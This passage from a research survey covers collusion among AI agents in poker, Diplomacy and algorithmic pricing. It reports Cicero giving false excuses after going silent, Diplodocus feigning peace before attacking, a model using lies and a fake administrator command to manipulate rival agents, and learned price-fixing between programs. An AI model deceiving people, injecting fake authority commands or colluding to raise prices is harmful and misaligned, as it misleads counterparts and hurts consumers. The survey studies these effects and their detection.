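Suppose Ann acts first, Ben second and Carol third. In all of these equilibria, Ann starts by checking. If Ben has the ace, he can bet immediately or check and wait for someone else to bet. In the simplest of the equilibria, the consequences are:

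- **Ben bets.** Carol folds. If Ann has the king, she calls half the time and loses an extra chip to Ben.
- **Ben checks.** If Carol has the queen, she bluffs half the time. Ben calls, and Carol loses an extra chip to him.

Ann has the king as often as Carol has the queen, so Ben earns the same whether he bets or checks. But the extra chip comes from Ann if he bets and from Carol if he checks.

Ben can't bet only when he has the ace, because Ann would notice and stop calling. He therefore also bluffs with the queen, half as often as he bets with the ace. These bluffs cost him nothing on average, and they give Ann back half of what his bets with the ace take from her. At most, Ben can bet with the ace half the time and bluff with the queen a quarter of the time. This moves 1/96 of a chip per hand from Ann to Carol:

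| Average chips per hand | Ben never makes the first bet | Ben bets as often as the equilibrium allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | −0.021 | −0.031 |
| Ben | −0.021 | −0.021 |
| Carol | +0.042 | +0.052 |

Ann loses 50% more, though she has made no mistake, and Ben gains nothing. A program trained only to maximise its own winnings has no reason to prefer one column to the other. Training could lead it to either one, so how much Ann loses may depend on chance.

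Players can also benefit from having trained together. In some of the equilibria, Carol sometimes bluffs with the jack, so Ben can occasionally call with the queen without losing by it. In others she never bluffs with the jack, and those calls only lose money. If Ben expects Carol to bluff and she never does, his average can fall from −0.021 to −0.031, even though both are playing equilibrium strategies. Copies that trained together have matching expectations, but a newcomer may not share them. This could have put Elias and Ferguson at a disadvantage, but nobody has measured such an effect in a game as large as hold'em.

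Billingham (2017), in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, found the same effect in an even smaller game: if the pot is large enough, one player can move profit between the other two without losing any of their own. Billingham suggests that this could have interesting consequences when the same people play repeatedly. Ben could reward Ann for past favours, or punish her, without giving up any of his winnings. Firms usually lose money when they retaliate, which makes their threats less believable, but Ben's threat doesn't have that weakness because he loses nothing by carrying it out.

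### Mistakes that benefit a third player

In two-player poker, you always gain from your opponent's mistakes, but with three players, an opponent's mistake can also cost you money. *Going Too Far & Implicit Collusion* (Morton, 1997), a post to an online poker newsgroup, explained how this happens.

In Morton's example, three hold'em players are waiting for the last shared card. Ann has a pair of kings, the best hand so far. Ben needs one more heart for a flush, and Carol has a pair of nines. Of the 42 unseen cards, 9 would give Ben the best hand, 4 would give it to Carol, and the other 29 would leave Ann ahead.

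Suppose the pot is $650, Ann bets $100 and Ben calls. Carol can now pay $100 for a 4 in 42 chance of winning the $850 in the pot. To keep things simple, assume that nobody bets again. Calling would lose Carol an average of $9.50, so she should fold. But if she calls anyway, Ann does not benefit:

| | Average effect of Carol's call |
|---|---|
| Ann | −$11.90 |
| Ben | +$21.40 |
| Carol | −$9.50 |

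If Carol folds, Ann wins the whole pot on the four cards that would have won it for Carol. If Carol calls, Ann loses on those four cards and gets only part of the benefit of Carol's $100, because Ben sometimes wins it. Ben's chances of winning are the same either way, but the pot is bigger if Carol calls.

A reply to Morton's post generalised the result and named it *Morton's theorem*. Let a, b and c be the number of cards that win for Ann, Ben and Carol if all three stay in. Let p be the size of the pot when Carol decides, measured in bets. Carol should call only if her possible winnings outweigh her possible losses:

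c × p > a + b, or p > (a + b)/c.

If Carol folds, Ann wins with her cards as well as with her own, but the pot is one bet smaller. Ann therefore prefers her to fold when

(a + c) × p > a × (p + 1), or p > a/c.

As long as Ben has some chance of winning, a/c is smaller than (a + b)/c. When the pot is between these two values, Carol's call is a mistake and also costs Ann money. Here the values are 7.25 and 9.5 bets, and the pot of 8.5 falls between them.

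Morton called this implicit collusion, because Ben and Carol come out ahead as a pair without having agreed on anything. It differs from tacit collusion in the economic sense because no threat or promise keeps Carol calling, and she would do better to stop. Another reply noted that nobody had shown how often such situations arise, and that some bad calls do help the leader, such as a call by someone hoping for a lower flush than Ben's.

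The two copies of o3 may have been in a similar position. One copy's honest bids lost it money but earned its twin slightly more, with Solly paying the difference. Any group of programs with the same weakness could take money from a better player this way. The effect should fade as programs improve, because it depends on someone making a mistake. But Ben's free transfers in Kuhn poker would remain even if everyone played perfectly.

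### When self-play is safe with many players

In both examples, one player's decision changes how much the other two win or lose against each other. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) shows that self-play is much safer in games where this doesn't happen.

If Ann, Ben and Carol play rock-paper-scissors and each chooses one move that counts against both of the others, Ann's score is her result against Ben plus her result against Carol. This is a *polymatrix game*, a game that splits into separate contests between pairs of players. If Ann chooses at random, she breaks even on average against Ben whatever he does, and the same goes for Carol. Ben and Carol can't lower her average score by planning together, and the result between Ben and Carol doesn't count towards it.

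MacQueen and Wright prove a more general version that requires the game to split, at least approximately, into two-player contests with fixed totals. The equilibria of the whole game must also be close to equilibria of each separate contest. Without this second condition, Ann's strategy might depend on winning from Carol what she loses to Ben, and she could lose overall if Carol changed her play. When both conditions hold, any self-play method whose average regret shrinks towards zero, such as CFR, produces a strategy with limited losses against any opponents. The limit gets tighter as the game comes closer to meeting the conditions exactly.

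This may help explain why Pluribus did so well without a guarantee. Since most hold'em hands soon come down to two players, the game may behave roughly like a set of two-player contests. But nobody has shown that full six-player hold'em meets the conditions. A market in which sellers can all gain at their customers' expense doesn't meet them if only the sellers count as players, because the sellers' total profit isn't fixed.

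### How much a deliberate team can win

If one person owned both Ben's and Carol's accounts in Morton's example, Carol's call would no longer be a mistake, because it would earn the owner an average of $11.90. Computer scientists study this kind of partnership in *adversarial team games*, where players who share their winnings face a common opponent. The partners usually can't send messages during play, but they can agree on anything beforehand.

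*Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Celli, Bongo and colleagues, 2019) uses a guessing game to show the value of an agreement between partners. The opponent secretly picks left or right, and each partner then guesses without seeing the other's guess. The team wins a prize, say $100, only if both guess correctly.

If the partners guess independently, the best they can do is choose at random. Each is right half the time, so both are right a quarter of the time and they win $25 on average. If they instead toss a coin before the game and both say left on heads and right on tails, they win half the time, or $50 on average. The opponent can't stop this even if they know the scheme, as long as the result of the toss stays secret.

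Celli and colleagues call the best possible scheme a *team-maxmin equilibrium with a coordination device*. The coordination device is the shared coin toss, or any other random draw that tells the partners which joint plan to use. The team chooses the probability of each joint plan to solve

max over the team's probabilities, min over the opponent's strategies, of the team's expected total winnings.

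The team maximises what it can win against an opponent who knows the scheme and responds as well as possible. In poker, a joint plan can also give a bet a secret meaning, such as "I have an ace". Everyone sees the bet, but only the partner knows which plan is in use. The copies of o3 had no secret plan, so anyone who paid attention could interpret their bids.

*Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2021) calculates what two partners can win from a third player in small games. The table shows the results for Kuhn poker and for Leduc poker, a slightly larger game with one private card each, one shared card and two rounds of betting. The last column averages the results over the opponent's seat. Three identical players who took turns in each seat would average zero, so this column shows the gain from teamwork.

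| Team's winnings in chips per hand | Opponent acts first | Opponent acts second | Opponent acts third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 4 cards | 0.038 | 0.027 | −0.042 | 0.008 |
| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 0.066 | 0.038 | −0.014 | 0.030 |
| Leduc poker, 4 ranks, one raise | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.085 | 0.123 |
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks, one raise | 0.277 | 0.345 | 0.293 | 0.305 |
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, two raises | 0.836 | 0.971 | 0.836 | 0.881 |

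Teamwork adds little in four-card Kuhn poker. As a team, Ben and Carol win 0.038 chips per hand from Ann, compared with 0.021 to 0.031 without teamwork in the equilibria that Szafron and colleagues found. Ann and Ben gain nothing by teaming up against Carol, who acts last. At best, they can hold her to 0.042 chips per hand, which she earns anyway when Ben never makes the first bet.

The gains are much larger in Leduc poker, where the partners have more chances to bet. In the version with two ranks, they win almost a chip per hand from an opponent who knows what kind of scheme they are using. An opponent who suspected nothing would probably lose even more.

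Simple schemes capture most of the possible gain. In the two-rank game with the opponent acting first, a team with a single joint plan wins 0.24 chips per hand. If the team secretly chooses between two plans, it wins 0.70, and with three it wins 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.84. In each plan, one partner follows fixed instructions and the other plays partly at random. Farina and colleagues note that such schemes are easy to understand, so human cheats could presumably learn them too.

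Finding the best scheme is much harder than following it. Farina and colleagues' algorithm took an hour and a half on a version of Leduc poker with fewer than 17,000 possible endings, and it failed to finish within six hours on liar's dice with four-sided dice. Hold'em is vastly larger, and we can't tell from these results how much a perfect team would win at a real poker table.

Two other approaches could eventually work in larger games. For the first, Celli and colleagues built a program that learns to coordinate by playing. The partners receive the same random signal before each game, and during training they learn to associate each signal with a joint plan. In small test games, the program came close to the best possible team strategy.

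*A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games* (Carminati, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) replaces the team with an imaginary coordinator. The coordinator can't see either partner's cards, but tells each of them what to do with every hand they might hold. This turns the contest into a two-player zero-sum game, so the guarantees of CFR and the other methods behind poker programs apply again. But the number of possible instructions grows very quickly with the number of hands.

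In all of this work, researchers decided in advance who was on the team and rewarded the partners for their combined winnings. The results show that programs can collude very effectively when someone sets them up that way, but not that programs rewarded only for their own winnings would form a team.

### Bot rings and how to detect them

*Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021) gives collusion in poker and in bidding as examples of teams whose members split the proceeds and want to avoid detection. Collusion is easier in online poker because one person can run several accounts. The accounts can share their private cards during a hand, which the calculations above exclude. In four-card Kuhn poker, two partners who compared cards would know that their opponent held one of the other two cards.

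Organised groups run poker bots on a large scale. Bloomberg's *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (Chellel, 2024) describes a group from Siberia that turned its bots into a business. But bots with the same owner don't necessarily play as a team. Accounts that all bet in the same way probably run the same software, though they may still play each hand independently, as the copies of Pluribus did.

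*Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) proposes a method for detecting collusion. For each pair of players, it estimates how much one player's decisions raised or lowered the other's expected winnings. Pairs who benefit unusually from each other's decisions are suspects. The method doesn't need a list of known tricks, so it could in principle catch a new scheme.

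The method measures the effects of play, so it can't show whether the players intended them. It would count Carol's bad call in Morton's example as help for Ben, and also the honest bids that one copy of o3 made just before the other copy's turn. An investigator would need other evidence, such as shared ownership or messages between the accounts, to tell a team from two players with the same bad habits.

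## What do games with alliances show about agents that can gain by cooperating?

Pluribus learned to beat professionals at six-player poker by playing only against itself. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suggest in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that this may have worked because poker players have few opportunities to cooperate. Sellers who could all earn more at high prices have many such opportunities. Researchers have mostly studied how agents handle these opportunities in the board game Diplomacy, where it is very hard to win without allies.

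In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. Each starts with three or four armies and fleets and competes for 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 centres wins. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, write down their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can support another player's attack, which often decides whether the attack succeeds. Promises aren't binding, so a player can offer support and then invade. If nobody wins outright, one common rule scores players in proportion to the square of the number of centres they hold, so three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. The scores always add up to 100%, so the total payoff is fixed, as in poker.

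In the *no-press* version, players can't talk. They signal through their moves instead, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit that doesn't need help.

### Self-play without human examples

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top players, or 78% after a correction for luck. But a program trained specifically to beat DORA won about 90% of their games.

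For the seven-player game, the researchers played one program against six copies of another, so an equal share of the score would be 14.3%. SearchBot in the table is an earlier program that learned from human games.

| Lone player | Six opponents | Lone player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
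| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |

The last two rows are the most revealing because the two versions of DORA differed only in the random numbers used during training, yet a single copy of either did badly against copies of the other.

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the game's number of equilibria. Suppose France and Germany want to attack a neighbour together. One must attack while the other supports, and their orders must match exactly. Either arrangement works if both players expect it. If each expects the other to attack, both will order support and neither will attack.

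DORA later played 50 games against people, with six people in each game. It averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five games. That is close to an equal share among seven players, so DORA was mediocre against people, whereas it had been superhuman in the two-player game. An expert who reviewed its games noted that it didn't account for "vindictiveness". In one game, it repeatedly expected Russia not to attack. DORA had trained only with copies of itself that looked for their best move on the current board, so it had probably never played against anyone who held a grudge.

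### Cooperating with strangers

In Diplomacy, it can be hard to tell whether an alliance failed because the players misunderstood each other or because one of them stood to gain by breaking it. The cooperative card game Hanabi removes the second possibility because all players share one score. They earn points by building five coloured stacks of cards in ascending order. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player can give a teammate a limited hint, discard a card or try to play one.

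Sokota and colleagues report that the method behind the Stratego program Ataraxos also set new records for Hanabi teams of two to five players, with the same program in every seat. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) write that earlier researchers had found that Hanabi programs trained by simple self-play did badly with people or humanlike partners.

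Suppose one program learns that a hint about colour means "play your newest card", and another learns that it means "discard your oldest card". Each does well when playing with copies of itself. In a mixed team, the first program gives a colour hint because the second's newest card is ready to play, and the second discards its oldest card instead. They fail to coordinate even though both are skilled and have the same goal. More self-play won't help, because each program already interprets its own copies' hints correctly.

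High prices among copies of one pricing program are therefore weak evidence about what it would do with unfamiliar rivals. Prices are easier to interpret than Hanabi hints, since a seller can match the price it sees, but punishments leave more room for misunderstanding. One program might respond to a price cut with a week of low prices, which its rival might treat as new undercutting rather than punishment. Researchers have directly tested how pricing programs behave with unfamiliar rivals by training them together and then re-matching them, as the next section describes.

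### Learning what people expect

Bakhtin and colleagues dealt with the problem by keeping self-play close to human habits. They first trained a network to imitate human Diplomacy players. During self-play, each player then maximised

expected score − λ × distance from human play.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The number λ sets how much that distance matters. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the best probability for each move is proportional to

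h × e^(v/λ),

where h is how often people choose the move and v is its expected score.

Suppose people choose a move 20% of the time, although it is worth two percentage points more than the only alternative. At λ = 0.1, the formula gives that move a probability of 23%, close to the human rate. At λ = 0.01, the probability is 65%, and at λ = 0.0001 the program almost always chooses the better move.

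The resulting program, Diplodocus, models the players as having values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, which allows for both players who act from habit and players who calculate carefully. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001. It therefore predicts roughly human behaviour from others while mostly maximising its own score.

The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a no-press tournament of 200 games with 62 people, the same tournament in which DORA scored 13%. Every game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. The organisers paid people by the hour to give them less reason to collude. The two versions averaged 27% and 26%, each with a standard error of 4 points, which were the highest averages among participants who played more than two games. The standard errors are too large to conclude that Diplodocus was better than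 the best people, but its lead over DORA is unlikely to be luck.

A program that started from human play and then trained freely scored 15% in a pool of mostly humanlike programs, compared with 29% for the better version of Diplodocus. Training apparently has to stay close to human play throughout, because self-play otherwise drifts away from it.

Cicero, the program in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, also exchanges messages with other players. A planning component predicts what everyone will do, based on the board and the messages so far, and chooses a move. A language model trained on about 40,000 human games with dialogue then writes messages that fit the plan. In 40 online games against 82 people who didn't know they were playing an AI, Cicero averaged a score of 25.8% and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

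Cicero's results don't show how much talking to other players helped it win. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero wins most games but finds that people are still better at communication and persuasion, so good tactics may explain much of its success.

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as largely honest, since they designed its messages to match the moves it planned. They also added a filter that blocked messages that would hurt its chances. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, describes how the two rules interacted. When Cicero planned to attack someone, any honest message would have revealed the plan, so the filter rejected them all and Cicero went silent. On the next turn, it would often apologise for not having seen the other player's message in time. It had presumably learned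 this excuse from human games, and players often forgave it.

Diplodocus could mislead people without words. In a game that Zijlstra played as Austria, it occupied one of his home centres, then appeared to make peace by repeatedly supporting his units. Once he had lowered his guard, it launched a crippling attack. Neither program had instructions to deceive anyone. Programs could still mislead people under a rule against false statements about plans, or under a ban on talking.

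### Why learners miss profitable alliances

Diplodocus and Cicero learned from people who already knew how to form alliances. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programs could discover alliances by themselves.

In the Gifting game, three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. When no one has any chips of their own colour left, the player who has received the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie share it.

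A version with one chip each shows the difficulty. Suppose Candy always throws her chip away:

| | Bob gives his chip to Ann | Bob throws his chip away |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann gives her chip to Bob** | Ann ½, Bob ½ | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
| **Ann throws her chip away** | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann ⅓, Bob ⅓ |

Ann and Bob both do better if they exchange chips than if they both throw them away. But each earns more by throwing their own away, whatever the other does. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players would gain by cooperating but each has a reason not to. On Lemonade Island, by contrast, neither ally could gain by moving away from the other. Hughes and colleagues found that 54% of 1,000 randomly generated three-player zero-sum games could produce a dilemma of this kind for two players, depending on how the third played.

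Three programs that learned independently soon stopped giving chips away and settled for a three-way tie. When the researchers replaced one of them with a bot that copied a learner's gifts, that learner began to give, so it could take advantage of reciprocity that already existed. The learners couldn't establish reciprocity themselves because everyone plays at random early in training, when a gift brings nothing in return and only helps a rival.

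Contracts solved the problem. When only two of the three programs could make binding deals, those two consistently shared the prize. The researchers then made the deals non-binding, but any program that failed to keep a promise within six turns was fined 1, as much as the whole prize. Because untrained programs break promises by accident, the fine alone would have taught them never to sign, so the researchers had to push them into signing random contracts during training. The programs then learned to keep their promises and form alliances, though they gave fewer chips than under binding contracts.

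A seller that raises its price first is in much the same position as the first player to give a chip away. Courts won't enforce a contract to fix prices, so sellers can't rely on the enforceable contracts that worked here. But Gifting lasts only 15 turns, while sellers may meet thousands of times, so reciprocity has far more room to develop. The failure of these learners doesn't show that pricing programs will fail to collude.

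### Broken promises and punishment

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied non-binding agreements. They let pairs of programs trained for no-press Diplomacy make deals about the next turn. In one version, a deal was a promise not to attack. In the other, it specified each side's exact moves. The programs simulated the outcomes of different deals and looked for ones that benefited both sides.

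Programs that could negotiate and always kept their deals won up to 2.5 times as often as programs that couldn't negotiate. The researchers then added deviators, which made deals but broke them whenever breaking them seemed to their advantage. Deviators won two to three times as often as the honest negotiators.

The best defence was punishment. After a broken promise, a sanctioning agent spent the rest of the game maximising

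its own chance of winning − the deviator's chance of winning.

Suppose one move would give the agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 15%, while another would give them 17% and 5%. An ordinary agent picks the first move. A sanctioning agent picks the second because it leads the deviator by 12 points instead of 5. It gives up 3 points of its own chance to lower the deviator's by 10. When most agents were sanctioning agents, deviators won much less often than the sanctioning agents did.

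The researchers also tuned a deviator to do as well as possible against six sanctioning agents. It kept 99.7% to 99.8% of its agreements. It usually broke the others late in the game, around turn 82 of 101 in the version with promises not to attack, when it had a lot to gain and its rivals had little power to retaliate. It won 1% to 2% more often than the sanctioning agents, so punishment removed nearly all the advantage of dishonesty.

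This kind of enforcement supports tacit collusion, but the sanctioning agents punished because the researchers had built them to, whether or not it was in their own interest. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that agents free to keep learning might stop if punishing began to hurt their own results. Repeated games against the same opponents could give agents more reason to punish. Sellers often face the same rivals indefinitely, and they may have no final turn on which cheating is safe.

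### Language models as allies

Unlike DORA, language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so different models may share enough conventions to cooperate. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired four models in every combination. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner's behaviour mattered more than whether it was a copy of the same model. The three larger models always cooperated with their own copies and with each other, but every pairing that included the smallest model, which usually defected, ended in mutual defection.

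The same work used a game in which two players want to choose the same evening out but prefer different ones. In one test mode, 11 of the 12 pairings settled mostly or entirely on the opera, the first player's favourite. The opera was also the first option listed, so a shared bias towards the first option may explain the coordination. Agents that had never met could easily share that convention, but DORA's separate training runs had no way to acquire it. Each pairing played only ten times per setting, and coordinating is harder in a market with many possible prices.

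Negotiating doesn't always help a model. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had models play France against six copies of a small model. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on their scale without negotiation, but by only 0.65 with it. They suggest that o3 became reluctant to take territory from its allies. However, their p-values (0.021 and 0.79) imply so much noise that the drop could easily be luck. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) also found that OpenAI's o1 won fewer supply centres when negotiation was allowed, and suggests that the volume of messages overwhelmed it. Both o3 and o1 are now old models.

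Negotiation also gives a model ways to manipulate other players. In another of Duffy and colleagues' experiments, a model playing Turkey tried to win over six enemies, all played by Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason or fairness. A fake command from an administrator succeeded about as often as the best of these methods, but shifted allegiances more than twice as far.

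Newer models still seem more agreeable than people. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a conquest game with secret objectives and private deals that players could break. People were significantly less reliable partners than the models. The models accepted 67.6% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56.3% for people. When the researchers revised the models' prompts based on this comparison, the models' win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. How a model negotiates by default is therefore a poor guide to how it will negotiate for a firm that has tuned its instructions to win.

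## Do pricing agents learn to collude, and does self-play teach it?

In simulations, sellers that use learning programs can keep prices high without negotiating. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let two programs set prices against each other until their behaviour settled. The programs could not communicate, and each was trained only to increase its own profit, but they consistently charged well above the competitive price.

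Economists still disagree about why. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may have failed to discover that a cut would be profitable.

### How a Q-learning seller works

The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. The market had the same demand and costs as Lee's, but two sellers instead of four. If the sellers compete, the price settles at 1.47 and each earns 0.223 per period. If both charge the monopoly price of 1.93, each earns 0.338, or 51% more.

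Every period, each seller picks one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, at the same time as the other. The sellers remember only the two prices from the period before, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. Each seller's program has a table with 15 entries per situation, one for each price it could charge, or 3,375 in total. Each entry is an estimate of all the future profit from charging that price in that situation.

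After each period, the program updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate in the next situation).

The learning rate, α, determines how quickly new experience replaces old. It was 0.15 in the main experiment, and the discount factor, δ, was 0.95.

Here is an invented example. Both sellers charged 1.81 last period, and a program's estimate for cutting its price to 1.70 is 6.60. By the demand formula, the cut earns 0.36 this period if the rival stays at 1.81. But the best estimate in the situation that follows is only 6.10, because the rival has usually responded to such cuts with low prices. The new estimate is

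0.85 × 6.60 + 0.15 × (0.36 + 0.95 × 6.10) = 6.53.

If both sellers stayed at 1.81 forever, each would earn 0.328 per period, worth 0.328/(1 − 0.95) = 6.56 in total. The cut now appears to be worth slightly less. The update rule contains nothing about punishment, but a program that follows it can learn to avoid price cuts if its rival reliably responds to them.

The program also needs to try prices that look bad, in case its estimates are wrong. In period t it picks a random price with probability e^(−βt), and otherwise picks the price with the highest estimate. With the main setting of β = 0.000004, it chooses at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. Training ends when neither program's strategy has changed for 100,000 periods.

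### The price war after a forced cut

Across 1,000 runs with the main settings, the average collusion index was 0.85. It stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 when Calvano and colleagues varied the learning rate and the amount of exploration. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period after training. The other program then cut its price too. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, whether the original cut was large or small. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and it reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3–4% on average.

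Two further tests support the idea that the programs had learned a strategy. Programs with no memory of past prices can't punish rivals, and their profits were only slightly above the competitive level. Programs that gave little weight to future profits also competed. At δ = 0.35 the index was 0.16, and an index of up to 0.12 can arise simply because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 options.

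With mid-range settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to learn, which would be 97 years for a shop that changed its price every hour. A firm could instead train its program in a simulation, where training takes seconds, but the program would then face a rival it had never trained against.

### Sellers that take turns

Real sellers rarely change their prices at the same moment. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, studied Q-learning programs that take turns setting prices. They sell identical products, so the cheaper seller gets every customer, and a price of p attracts 1 − p units of demand. At the monopoly price of 0.5, each seller earns 0.125 per period.

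On its turn, a program looks only at its rival's current price. Its own new price will stay in place for two periods, so Klein changed the last part of the update rule to

profit this period + δ × profit next period + δ² × best estimate at its next turn.

When the programs had only a few prices to choose from, they often learned collusive equilibria, with punishments for price cuts. With more prices, they increasingly settled into cycles, undercutting each other step by step until one jumped back to a high price. Economists call these *Edgeworth cycles* and have observed them in petrol markets.

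The cycles produced higher average prices than competition would, but they were generally not equilibria, so at least one seller could have earned more by changing its strategy. Klein's competitive benchmark was demanding, because even competitive sellers in this game go through price cycles and, with seven possible prices, earn about half the monopoly profit.

### Strategy or poor exploration?

An older experiment shows why high prices are weak evidence of collusion. As Calvano and colleagues describe it, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) had Q-learning programs choose how much to produce. The programs produced less than they would have under competition, which raised prices. But the effect was larger for programs that had no memory and ignored the future. Such programs cannot sustain collusion, so they must have failed to learn their best strategy.

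Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) that much of what Calvano and colleagues found could also be a failure to learn. They studied a version with only two prices, competitive and monopoly. A strategy then sets a price after each of four possible outcomes, so there are 16 strategies and 256 pairs, few enough to check them all.

They found two collusive equilibria. One is the grim trigger, in which sellers punish a price cut permanently. The other is *win-stay, lose-shift*, in which a seller charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. After one seller cuts its price, both charge the low price for one period and then return to the high price.

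In 1,000 simulations, 41% of pairs ended up with win-stay, lose-shift; 2% with the grim trigger; and 4% with permanent competition. The other 53% did not reach an equilibrium, though some of them still charged high prices. The programs therefore learned to collude fairly often in this small game, but much less systematically than one would infer from their prices.

This analysis also explains why learning is so slow. Cooperation can't be profitable while the rival still picks most of its prices at random. In these simulations, win-stay, lose-shift became an equilibrium only after about 12,300 periods, when random choices had fallen below 29%. Both sellers then had to try the high price in the same period by chance, often several times, and this became less likely as they explored less. When den Boer and colleagues reduced exploration ten times faster, the share of collusive equilibria fell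 from 46% to 16%.

The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm. It adds that rivals would have to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, which would itself suggest an agreement. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that firms make much use of Q-learning.

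Other researchers have looked for the cause in how the programs learn. According to den Boer and colleagues, Abada and Lambin suggest that the programs explore too little. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes point out that Q-learning updates only its estimate of the value of the price it charged. When their programs also updated the estimates for every other price they could have charged, prices fell to the competitive level. Pluribus learned in a similar way, by working out what each alternative bet would have won. Some pairs of regret-based learners also end up with competitive prices, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*.

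Banchio and Mantegazza proposed that prices can rise without any punishment through what they call *spontaneous coupling*. When one seller tries a high price, its rival earns more at whatever price it is charging, so the rival raises its estimate of what that price earns. If this happens repeatedly, both sellers' estimates can drift upwards together, even though neither is reacting to the other.

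The idea implies that prices should rise more when the same two sellers keep meeting. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, using programs whose prices came almost entirely from a Q-learning table. Some programs kept the same partner for 8,000 rounds, while others regularly switched among three partners. Keeping the same partner raised the collusion index, averaged over training, by 0.27, and the effect appeared in all 20 paired runs.

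In half of the runs, the programs could not see their rival's prices, so they could not punish a cut. Having a fixed partner still raised their final prices by as much as in the full experiment. Arslan and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and only about half of their predictions about spontaneous coupling were correct, so the exact cause is uncertain. But the result shows that Q-learning programs can keep prices high without enforcement.

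### How well do the learned punishments work?

The punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed could still matter where sellers can see each other's prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, then switched off learning to examine the finished strategies. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, which confirmed the main result.

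However, a forced price increase also set off a price war in 94% of pairs. This is odd behaviour for a cartel, although a strategy could in theory punish any departure from the usual price. In 89% of pairs, the two strategies led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from all 225 possible situations. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar figure, 92%, and took it as a sign that the programs reliably restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reply that such a pair would recover after any disturbance, so its recovery after a price cut is weak evidence of punishment.

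The most important test compared each program's learned strategy with the most profitable response to its rival, which could include any series of price cuts and recoveries, not just a single cut. A computer can calculate this best response exactly when the rival's strategy is fixed. The best response earned 17.5% more than the learned strategy, and only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing one.

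Calvano and colleagues had reported a much smaller loss from imperfect play, averaging 0.2%, and concluded that even a very smart opponent could hardly exploit their programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this figure counts only the gain from changing a single move. They also trained five pairs for longer, using the original stopping rule, and the best response still gained 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, but the gain is large enough to take seriously.

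The learned reactions therefore deter a simple cheat, but they wouldn't deter one that could plan several moves ahead. The programs never found these better plans because they had nearly stopped experimenting by the time their rival's behaviour became predictable. Earlier, the rival had been choosing prices at random, so the programs had learned little about how it would eventually respond.

Newer methods learn faster. In Frick's experiments, programs that could choose any price sometimes reached a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. This weakens the objection that learning takes too long. But Frick also tested the learned punishments with one-period price cuts, so it remains unclear how well they would deter a program that undercuts more cleverly.

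### Meeting a new rival

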